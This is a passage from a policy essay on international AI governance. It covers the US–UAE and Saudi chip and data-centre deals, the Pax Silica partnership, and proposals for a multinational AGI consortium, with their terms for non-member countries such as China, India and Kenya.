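Trump was in Abu Dhabi that week to unveil a planned 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres. Belfield expected the leading cluster to need about that much power in 2030. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the first gigawatt as part of the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, the UAE's main AI company, would lead a consortium with American partners. A week later, OpenAI, G42 and several other companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus. G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.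 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, hopes to turn AI services into an export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

Saudi Arabia's deals centre on Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched the same month. Nvidia agreed to supply several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000, and AMD announced a $10 billion collaboration. In November 2025 the two governments signed an AI partnership, and xAI said it would develop a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain.

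### From announcement to operation

A data centre can be announced before its chips are licensed for export. US law keeps most licensing information confidential, so outsiders usually learn about a licence when the government or a company announces it.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that earlier licences had let it install the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. It was using them to run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others for its customers. Licences granted in September would let it add the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s. Later in November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much faster GB300 chips.

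A GB300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at training, so each of those two licences was equivalent to about 87,500 H100s. Abecassis and colleagues had counted 79,000 in the six G7 countries other than the United States. One Gulf company was therefore allowed to buy slightly more AI computing power than those six countries had in total the month before, although the count of existing chips was probably incomplete.

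The licences are still small compared with the plans. In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for the UAE to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, of which G42 would get a fifth. G42's licence covers about a third of one year's share. If a GB300 needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 35,000 of them would use 70 megawatts, and a full 5-gigawatt campus could power 2.5 million.

| | Announced | Licensed in 2025 | Built or delivered | Running |
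|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | Two buildings for the first 200 MW | Being commissioned in December 2026 |
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion of spending from 2023 to 2029 | The equivalent of 60,400 A100s, on top of earlier licences | The equivalent of 21,500 A100s by November 2025 | Yes, as a cloud service |
| Humain | More than 6 GW | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Under construction, and on schedule according to the company | Some older inference chips in Dammam |

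The campus is the most important project to follow because it is supposed to reach frontier scale. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, they were entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before customers use it. The developers were close to meeting their promise to have this part operating in 2026, but 200 megawatts is only 4 per cent of the planned total.

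The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centres. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a single leading cluster would cost more than twice that in 2026.

### What the Gulf states promised

The most unusual condition is the UAE's commitment, as described by the White House, to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. If the UAE completed the whole campus, it would have to fund another 5 gigawatts of data centres in the United States.

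But "invest in" and "finance" can be interpreted in many ways. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that also holds stakes in AI laboratories, was already a founding investor in OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States. Without a published baseline, outsiders can't tell how much of the promised money is new, or whether a minority stake in a data centre counts as financing all of it.

American companies are also supposed to run most of the machines. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in May 2025 that they would operate the data centres and offer American-managed cloud services across the region. If the division Reuters reported holds, four fifths of the chips would go to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, which decide who can rent them and answer to American regulators. G42 would have more freedom with the remaining fifth.

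Both Gulf companies have had to distance themselves from China. G42 began removing Huawei equipment and selling its Chinese investments before Microsoft put $1.5 billion into it in April 2024. Humain's chief executive has said the company won't buy from Huawei.

The Commerce Department said the November 2025 licences came with rigorous security and reporting requirements, but it didn't publish them. They may resemble the rules of a September 2024 American scheme for approving foreign data centres. That scheme requires operators to meet standards for physical security and cybersecurity, report regularly on their chips and customers, and admit American officials for on-site reviews. An AI consortium would need most of the same rules, and the Gulf deals suggest that some governments will accept them in exchange for enough chips.

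### Who could cut the supply

The US government can stop the next shipment of chips by refusing a licence. It could also suspend an existing licence, or order American companies to stop providing software, repairs and cloud services. The chips already in Abu Dhabi would still work for a while, but failed parts would be hard to replace, and within a few years the machines would fall far behind new ones.

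A government can also lose access to the models while its chips are running normally. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States. A State Department representative, asked about the restrictions at that month's Pax Silica summit, said that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive". The official reason was a risk that someone could compromise the models, so the order wasn't aimed at the partners, but it cut them off too, and they had no vote on it.

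In *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council brief, Scott and Pan (2026) describe a growing fear in Europe and elsewhere that the United States could use a "kill switch" on AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement. They recommend that Washington give its partners better assurances of continued service and help them build systems from a mixture of American and allied technology. Assurances would help less than mixed systems, which would make a complete shutdown harder, because partners could not enforce them.

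The UAE has some leverage because the machines are on its territory. It could cut off their electricity, stop work on the later phases or, in an extreme case, seize the chips. The more of its computing power the United States puts in Abu Dhabi, the more seriously it has to take such threats. But if the UAE seized the chips, it would get no more of them and would put its investments in the United States at risk. At the 200-megawatt scale, the UAE has much more to lose from a quarrel than the United States does.

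### Drones and dispersed sites

A third country can interrupt the supply by force. On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE. Another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. These were ordinary cloud data centres, not part of the new campus.

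Iran later named the campus itself as a target. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, cites a Reuters report that the UAE would replace the single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. The reports of two finished buildings came three months later, so the UAE may be keeping what it has built and dispersing the later phases. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that state-backed companies had taken measures to protect workers at the height of the war and continued building.

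Smaller sites would limit the damage from any one attack, but they would also cost more and make large training runs harder. Inference would be affected much less, since each site can run its own copy of the model. A dispersed campus might therefore serve customers across the region well but be much less suitable for training the next frontier model.

The attacks also complicate MacAskill's proposal to put half of a consortium's data centres outside the United States. Writers on AI deterrence mostly discuss strikes meant to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous lead, but the drones in the Gulf hit data centres as part of a regional war with other causes. When choosing host countries, a consortium would have to consider each country's enemies as well as its electricity prices and loyalty.

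### Energy, capital and China

Supporters of the deals point out that AI companies need enormous amounts of electricity and money, and that the Gulf states have both. They can also build quickly, while some American cities have suspended approvals of new data centres. But the UAE's power supply is limited too. At full capacity, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

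The argument about China is more contested. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, argued that if the United States refused to sell chips to friendly countries, they would buy Chinese ones and build their AI industries on Chinese technology. That could become true in time. But in June 2025 an American export official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. Huawei couldn't have come close to supplying the 500,000 advanced chips a year in the UAE's preliminary agreement, so the United States could have asked for stricter conditions without immediately losing the Gulf to China.

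Critics worry that Chinese companies will get the chips anyway. Smuggling a few loose chips is fairly easy, but a full rack of GB300s weighs more than a tonne, and an inspector can check that it is still there. Remote use is harder to detect. A Chinese developer could rent computing time through a company registered elsewhere and train a model without moving any hardware. American operators can check their customers' identities, so the risk is greatest for the chips that G42 and Humain run themselves.

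The other concern is how the Gulf governments will use AI at home. Neither country is a democracy, and both punish criticism of their rulers. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American officials believed ToTok, a messaging app linked to G42, was a spying tool for the Emirati government. The app's creators denied it. A chip licence can restrict who uses the hardware, but it is poorly suited to stopping a government from using a language model to read its citizens' messages. Belfield would admit only liberal democracies as founders of an allied project, which would rule out both countries. The United States has applied a looser test that gives more weight to money, energy and limited ties to China than to whether a country is democratic.

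### How Pax Silica grew

The State Department uses Pax Silica to coordinate countries that supply different parts of the AI industry, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed the founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American technology policy institute ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

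Qatar became the eighth member of Pax Silica on 12 January 2026, according to MeriTalk, and the UAE signed soon afterwards. India followed in February and the Philippines in April (Asia Society, 2026). Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina were among the new signatories at the June summit. The total depends on who is included. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan.

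The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU in June, saying it wanted more secure chip supplies and new opportunities for European business. Its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), also presents international cooperation as a contribution to Europe's own "tech sovereignty". The Commission had just adopted measures to strengthen European technology, so it was joining an American partnership while trying to depend less on foreign suppliers. This is a sensible hedge as long as membership requires so little of the EU.

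Most governments described as part of Pax Silica have signed one or more of three separate documents.

| Document | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Secure supply chains for AI |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | June 2026 | 35 | Light regulation, investment and wider use of AI |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10, with three more expected | Protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure |

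A country becomes a member by signing the founding declaration. The 35 signatories of the June statement include at least ten that hadn't joined, and some press reports have confused the two groups. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the governments support rules that favour innovation and plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips. They also intend to expand access to computing power and explore exporting AI systems together. A country can support these aims without accepting any of the security commitments in the other two documents.

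The ten governments behind the November declaration have gone a little further. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They intend to protect sensitive technology, including the knowledge needed to make it, and infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. Five working groups will cover subjects including supply chains and AI adoption. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the initiative also aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

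Downs and colleagues recommended that the most eager countries set strict terms first and admit others afterwards. Pax Silica has done almost the reverse, collecting many signatures on a vague text and then asking a smaller group to commit to more. This recruits members faster, but later members haven't agreed to anything strict and can stay in the group while declining the stricter terms.

### What members receive and owe

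In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They also encourage joint work on frontier models. The declaration sets no quantities or deadlines for these aims, and it gives members no way to complain if they can't buy chips or use a model.

The more concrete benefits are small. At the June summit, American officials announced $50 million in foreign assistance and a workforce programme with Stanford University, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). They also introduced Pax Pass, which would speed up shipments of AI equipment through Panama. In March, the State Department had said it intended to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) examined public records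 in November and couldn't establish how much of this the government had spent, or whether Congress had approved it. Even the full $250 million would be less than 5 per cent of the projected cost of the leading cluster in 2026.

In return, members accept a general duty to help protect sensitive technology, screen investments and resist unfair trade practices. They don't have to pay a subscription, buy American chips or stop trading with China. However, Gizmodo quotes Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, as saying that members could block China's Belt and Road Initiative by denying it ports, highways and other transport links.

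The Philippines could bear a much heavier burden from Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership its leaders joined. Its government has agreed to a 4,000-acre industrial hub at New Clark City, north of Manila, and people living nearby would bear much of that burden. Maxwell reports that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, and that more than 70 organisations have formed a network to oppose Pax Silica. Farmers and activists fear shortages of water and electricity and the displacement of hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

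Bean acknowledges the main criticisms: Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still defends it as the best-placed group of its kind. In Chinese state media, Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) condemns it as an exclusive bloc that will raise costs for everyone, but also calls its principles "feeble". Both charges can't be entirely right, because a group too weak to coordinate its members could hardly shut China out of global supply chains, and so far the weakness is easier to demonstrate.

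### Access without a vote

Neither the Gulf deals nor Pax Silica resemble a consortium in the ways that matter most to MacAskill and Belfield.

| | Abu Dhabi campus | Pax Silica | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | G42 builds the site, and American companies are due to have most of the chips | No common property | Members own shares in MacAskill's plan |
| Votes | None over American models or export rules | None | Divided by shares in MacAskill's plan |
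| Access to models | As customers, if American rules allow it | An aim | Members decide jointly when to deploy a model |
| Right of exit | The UAE can stop building, but needs American permission to send the chips elsewhere | No exit rule, so a member can simply stop taking part | Intelsat required three months' notice and payment of debts |

A government that mainly wants a strong AI industry at home might still prefer the Gulf arrangement to a share in a consortium. Late buyers in MacAskill's project might never affect a major decision. The UAE has no influence over major decisions either, but its own company could end up controlling a fifth of the chips on a very large campus.

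The vote matters more if AI becomes powerful enough to threaten other countries. Customers can't ask for a pause, inspect a dangerous model before its release or stop the owner from using it against them. Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, argues that alliances provide a kind of "Collaborative Sovereignty", according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). When countries pool sovereignty, each usually gains some control over the others, as the founders of the European Coal and Steel Community did. Pax Silica's members have gained regular meetings with American officials, who still decide alone which models to restrict.

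### A first stage or a substitute

There is a reasonable case that these arrangements are a first step towards a joint project. At least seven of the nine countries that MacAskill wants as founders belong to Pax Silica, including all four of his chip countries. Their officials already meet to discuss export controls, investment and security, which a joint project would have to deal with. The Gulf deals add some experience with licensed chips and foreign data centres. Intelsat also began with interim terms that heavily favoured the United States, and its members replaced them within nine years.

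But Intelsat's first agreement obliged the members to negotiate permanent terms and gave the allies some votes in the meantime. Pax Silica has no such obligation and none of the triggers in the published plans. Its declarations also leave frontier AI to private companies. Helberg wants governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, and a joint project with a monopoly on large training runs would be among the most restrictive AI policies possible.

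The arrangements could make a consortium less likely. MacAskill and Belfield expect the United States to share some control because it needs its partners' chips, money and cooperation on security. The Gulf states are already supplying money and electricity in return for chips, and Pax Silica's members are promising to cooperate on security in return for very little. Washington negotiates the most valuable deals with one country at a time, so the partners can't bargain as a bloc, as MacAskill recommends. If the United States can get most of what it needs this way, it has little reason to give its partners a vote in a consortium.

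The contracts would also be an obstacle. If the Abu Dhabi campus grows as planned, Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and G42 will all have rights to parts of it. A later consortium that wanted the campus's computers would have to buy these companies out or persuade them to work for a board of governments. Each gigawatt added on the present terms would make a buyout more expensive.

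## Countries left outside

The Gulf states at least have money and electricity to trade for chips, but most countries have little to bargain with. A successful consortium would decide which AI those countries could buy and which they could build. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal have about 760 million people, compared with about 7.5 billion in the other 184 members of the United Nations.

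### Terms for non-members

MacAskill proposes the most detailed terms for countries that don't join. A country is in good standing if it verifiably hasn't trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission and hasn't launched a cyberattack or any other attack on a member. Under the draft treaty Forethought published, people in such a country can pay to use some of the project's models remotely, and its companies can trade in AI-developed products. Its government receives part of the profits. Members promise to give it a fair share of any resources that AI makes newly valuable, and not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that aren't in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

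The draft's offer to non-members is limited because only members have the right to buy frontier chips, which it defines as the H100 or better. India could meet every condition and still be unable to run a large model on new machines of its own. It would have to buy shares or depend on remote access to the models the project chose to make available.

The penalty would grow with time. A ban on AI-related trade covers a modest part of the economy today, but it would cover nearly all of it if AI comes to design most medicines and run most factories. The ban would also become more expensive for members such as Germany and Japan, which would lose their own sales to any large country they punished.

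Members would decide by a two-thirds vote which countries are in good standing. Until other governments buy shares, the United States might control that vote by itself. The draft gives an accused country no hearing and no right of appeal.

Hausenloy and colleagues offer countries outside MAGIC only the chance to join. Since a treaty can't bind a country that hasn't signed it, the members would enforce their ban abroad by refusing to export AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. They would also refuse these exports to any member that broke the rules. Companies everywhere could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud.

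MAGIC's first products are supposed to be scientific discoveries, perhaps including a cure for cancer. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing, and Hausenloy and colleagues count on that to attract members. But a cure gives countries a reason to join only if non-members can't have it, and it would be very hard to defend withholding a cancer treatment from patients because their government hasn't signed a treaty.

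Belfield separates access to chips from membership of the joint project. A country outside the project could still import advanced chips if it joined the proposed International AI Agency and followed its safety rules. A country that refused couldn't build up a large stock of them. It might still receive chips with deliberately slow connections between them, so the chips couldn't work together on a frontier training run.

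The Centre for Future Generations proposal, by Petropoulos and colleagues, has the mildest terms for non-member countries. Besides the partial membership described earlier, it would let their universities and businesses take part in particular programmes under strict security. However, a company from a full member country could lose access because of its ties to an untrusted government, and a member that passed on technology without permission could be expelled.

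| Plan | What outsiders could get | What they would have to do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" | Some models, trade, part of the profits, a promise about sovereignty | Train no frontier models without permission and attack no member | No AI-related trade |
| Belfield's partnership | Chips for countries with approved rules, safety evidence for rivals | Accept international safeguards | No large stock of advanced chips |
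| MAGIC | An invitation to join | Stop advanced AI development | No AI chips or chipmaking equipment |
| CERN for AI | Partial membership, or a place in some programmes | Pay and meet the entry criteria, or follow security rules | No access to sensitive work |
| *Situational Awareness* | Peaceful benefits | Build no superintelligence | Loss of the benefits |
| Amodei's coalition | Benefits, and later membership | Support the coalition and meet its standards | No chips or chipmaking equipment for adversaries |
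| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Membership open to all | Stay within limits announced in advance | Intervention against the project |
| Oxford blueprint | Possibly licensed or open models | Nothing specified | None |

### The reserved 10 per cent

MacAskill divides half of the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing equally among them, and half according to population. If *N* countries qualify and have *P* people between them, a country with *p* people receives

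5% ÷ *N* + 5% × *p* ÷ *P*.

The table assumes that all 184 non-founders qualify, that together they have 7.5 billion people, and that the project distributes $100 billion of profit in a year. The populations are round figures.

| Country | Population | From the equal half | From the population half | Total | Payment | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 0.4 million | 0.027% | 0.000% | 0.027% | $27 million | $69 |
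| Kenya | 55 million | 0.027% | 0.037% | 0.064% | $64 million | $1.16 |
| India | 1,450 million | 0.027% | 0.967% | 0.994% | $994 million | $0.69 |

MacAskill's formula is a compromise between treating states equally and treating people equally, and it favours small states heavily. India would get 36 times as much as Iceland in total, but Iceland would get 100 times as much per person. Dividing the whole 10 per cent by population would give everyone $1.33, while dividing it equally among countries would give each Indian less than four cents.

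The United States' 52 per cent would be worth about $150 per American, although the American government, unlike the outsiders, would have invested in the project. One line of the draft gives members the same benefits as outsiders, so the founders might also draw on the reserved pool, which would make the payments in the table 5 to 9 per cent smaller.

None of this would change much for Kenya or India unless the profits were enormous. The project would have to distribute $7.5 trillion to pay people outside the founding group an average of $100 a year. That might be possible if AGI did most of the world's work, but a project that spent all its income on the next training run would pay nothing for years.

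India's 0.994 per cent share is just below the investment needed for a seat on the board of governors. It presumably wouldn't count towards a seat anyway, because India wouldn't have paid for it.

The draft also leaves open what happens to the share of a country that loses its good standing. China's share would be worth about $970 million for every $100 billion of profit. If forfeited shares went back to the members, the members would make money by finding fault with large countries. Giving the money to the remaining outside countries would remove that incentive.

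### China's invitation and Taiwan's absence

MacAskill keeps Taiwan out of the founding group because China claims the island and normally refuses to join organisations that treat it as a state. As a founder, Taiwan would have the same formal standing as Japan or Germany. The draft later invites "economic areas" as well as countries, so Taiwan could join as Chinese Taipei without anyone settling whether it is a country. The World Trade Organization used a similar formula. China joined in December 2001, and Taiwan joined as a separate customs territory a few weeks later.

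Taiwan makes the chips that the project depends on, but it would have no founder's vote, no part of the encrypted weights and no access to the kill switches. The promise to protect "any country's national sovereignty" might not cover Taiwan, because most governments don't recognise it as a country. It might not qualify for the reserved pool either. A Taiwanese government could fairly ask why it should accept this for the sake of Chinese membership that may never happen.

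If China joined, it could buy the best American chips, which export controls now restrict, and would receive profits in proportion to its investment. But Chinese developers would need the project's permission for their largest training runs, and the United States could apparently refuse it with its own votes. Even if China bought all 23 per cent of the equity on sale, it couldn't block a major decision by itself. Its companies are only some months behind the frontier, so it would give up a strong position for a minority share in an American-led monopoly.

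If China stayed out, it might not count as a country in good standing. The draft excludes any country that has carried out cyberattacks on members, and several of the founders have accused China of doing so. The draft doesn't specify whether old attacks count. Without an amnesty, China could lose the benefits of good standing before breaking any rule about AI.

Belfield thinks Chinese membership is unlikely because of the risk of espionage and theft, but that objection is somewhat weaker against MacAskill's design. Only founders would host the machines or hold parts of the weights, so China could own shares without having access to either. It would still get a board seat if it invested enough, and a well-placed board member can learn a lot. Restricting what China could see would also make membership less reassuring to it.

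Belfield would keep China outside the partnership and negotiate with it. The partnership could share selected details of its training runs and redacted versions of its risk assessments and safety tests. It might also accept inspections, or cryptographic monitoring that lets a rival check how the chips are being used without seeing the work itself. The American and Russian nuclear treaties relied on specially built equipment for a similar purpose. These measures would require much less of both governments than a shared project would, so it is easier to imagine them agreeing.

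### Whether benefits prevent theft and attack

A simple calculation shows how large MacAskill's benefits would have to be to discourage outsiders from stealing the weights. Suppose a theft is worth *G* to a government, its benefits as an outsider in good standing are worth *B*, and the members have a probability *q* of discovering the theft and agreeing who was responsible. Losing the benefits is a sufficient deterrent only if

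*q* × *B* > *G*.

If the consortium's members would catch one thief in four, the benefits an outside country would lose if caught have to be worth more than four times as much as the stolen model to deter theft. One in four may be optimistic, because theft of a file is hard to detect.

The payment would be far too small to deter China from stealing the weights or building a rival. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, values the country's core AI industries at about $175 billion in 2025. For every $100 billion of profit, China's payment from the reserved pool would equal about 0.5 per cent of that value. Trade and the promise about sovereignty would matter far more to China. Kenya would find the payment more useful, but it was never likely to do either. The benefits are therefore least effective as a deterrent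 against the few countries that could do the most damage.

Other writers argue that exclusion itself makes a rival dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, warns that an aggressive American bid for exclusive control could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, possibly a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. Belfield similarly argues that a rival that can't win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten to escalate. Its threats could include sanctions, blockades and strikes.

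The evidence so far only partly supports this argument. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, and China has responded mainly by developing its own chips and models. But the restrictions have not forced China's leaders to believe that their country would be permanently at the mercy of others, as a consortium close to AGI might. The American oil embargo of 1941 is more worrying because it helped persuade Japan's leaders to go to war before their supplies ran out.

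Sharing nuclear technology has also failed. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI consortium would run less risk of such misuse if it offered only remote access, because it could cut off a user who tried something dangerous.

But access is also a less convincing reward if the supplier can cut it off. After Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a Dutch state secretary, Aerdts (2026), confirmed to parliament that Dutch and European users had lost access, and that Europe had no say and no way to appeal. The Netherlands is one of MacAskill's proposed founders, and a country outside the founding group would have even more reason to discount a promise of access.

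Outsiders also couldn't check the promise that matters more to them. MacAskill requires them to show verifiably that they aren't training frontier models, but gives them no right to verify that members aren't preparing to use AI against them. I think this is the weakest part of his offer to China. Payments and trade do little to reassure a government that fears a surprise attack, but the evidence Belfield would share might. The two approaches would work better together, with money and trade for countries that mainly want the benefits, and inspections and negotiated limits for the few that could build a rival project.

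### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founding members. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes it as an intergovernmental body created by treaty.

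WAICO's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. President Xi presented it as China's answer to a call from the Global South, the poorer and middle-income countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no joint laboratory, shared computers or limits on training, so WAICO isn't a rival consortium in MacAskill's sense.

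MacAskill expects non-members to decide one by one whether to accept good standing, but WAICO could change the bargaining. If China and 28 other countries discussed the terms together, they could demand better ones, or trade AI products among themselves to reduce the effect of the threatened embargo. But their interests differ a lot. Russia would be an obvious candidate for exclusion under MacAskill's rules, while Indonesia has also endorsed the American-backed Kyoto Vision on science. Kazakhstan has joined WAICO, the Kyoto Vision and a third initiative on the control of frontier AI.

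### The call for control of frontier AI

That third initiative began in September 2026, when the leaders of Norway and Finland, with other mostly middle-ranking states, called for stronger oversight. On 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, and the statement remained open to others.

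The signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should test models before releasing them, as a mandatory step, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed levels of capability.

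The third request is especially relevant to a staged plan because it would give outsiders their own trigger. A sufficiently capable model would lead to a meeting they could attend. They wouldn't own the model or vote on its release, but they wouldn't have to wait for the founders to offer shares.

Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, four of MacAskill's nine founding countries, signed the call for oversight. So did the United Arab Emirates, which depends on American licences for its chips. Most of the signatories had no frontier models, and Stanciuc points out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

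Three of the absentees signed a related text in Paris on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The companies agreed to disclose their models' known risks and to have ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. Governments and companies plan to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a public repository, which would help countries that can't afford their own testing institutes.

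The Paris text is weaker than the September call in two ways. Companies promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. But two of the leading American developers signed it, although their government didn't, so outsiders may be able to get some transparency directly from companies. If a consortium absorbed those companies' frontier work, as MacAskill and Belfield want, outsiders would have to negotiate for the same transparency again with its members.

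Governments are also working together on AI in larger and smaller groups. According to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July was the first time all UN members had gathered specifically to discuss AI governance. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers cooperation between the two countries on computing power, defence and security. Two countries can turn an agreement into shared computers much more easily than the full UN membership can.

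### The fairness objection

Poorer countries would be as affected by AGI as the founding countries, and perhaps less able to protect themselves. At the launch of WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Nearly all the plans fail to meet that standard. The founding countries in MacAskill's plan have less than a tenth of the world's population, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

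MacAskill admits that his founding group is unjust but doubts that anything fairer is feasible. Outsiders could join later, but only by buying equity. If the project sold it at a valuation of $1 trillion, which is what he expects the largest training run to cost, a one per cent stake would cost $10 billion, roughly half of what Kenya's government collects in taxes in a year. In practice, most poor countries could get the reserved payment but no influence.

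In a footnote, Belfield gives two moral arguments for sharing access and benefits. One is that everyone should benefit from such a powerful technology, and the other is that people who share its risks have a particular claim. Belfield adds that international agreements often look more like deals. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries that provide genetic resources, such as plants useful for medicines, can claim a share of the benefits. Similarly, developers train AI on text and images from all over the world, so poorer countries might ask for something in return for their data.

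The comparison is helpful but shows how little the excluded countries have to bargain with. A government can refuse to let a company collect plants, but AI companies have already copied much of the public internet. New material, such as medical records or recordings of less common languages, would give a country more leverage. Belfield's other suggestion is more promising. Someone could misuse AI in a country with weak safeguards and harm people elsewhere, just as a disease can escape from a badly run laboratory and spread across borders. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for safety institutes and secure access in poor ones. Belfield leaves the details of these deals to further research.

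Hausenloy and colleagues answer the objection more directly by opening MAGIC to every country and promising to share its benefits equitably. They say that developing countries have trouble controlling large technology companies on their own and may suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI. Yet they would limit the most sensitive research to a smaller group for security reasons, so many members would have to trust work they could not see. Universal membership would give a country like Kenya a recognised right to complain and a claim on the benefits, which is more than MacAskill offers. Kenya's ability to stop something it feared would depend on MAGIC's voting rule, which the proposal does not specify.
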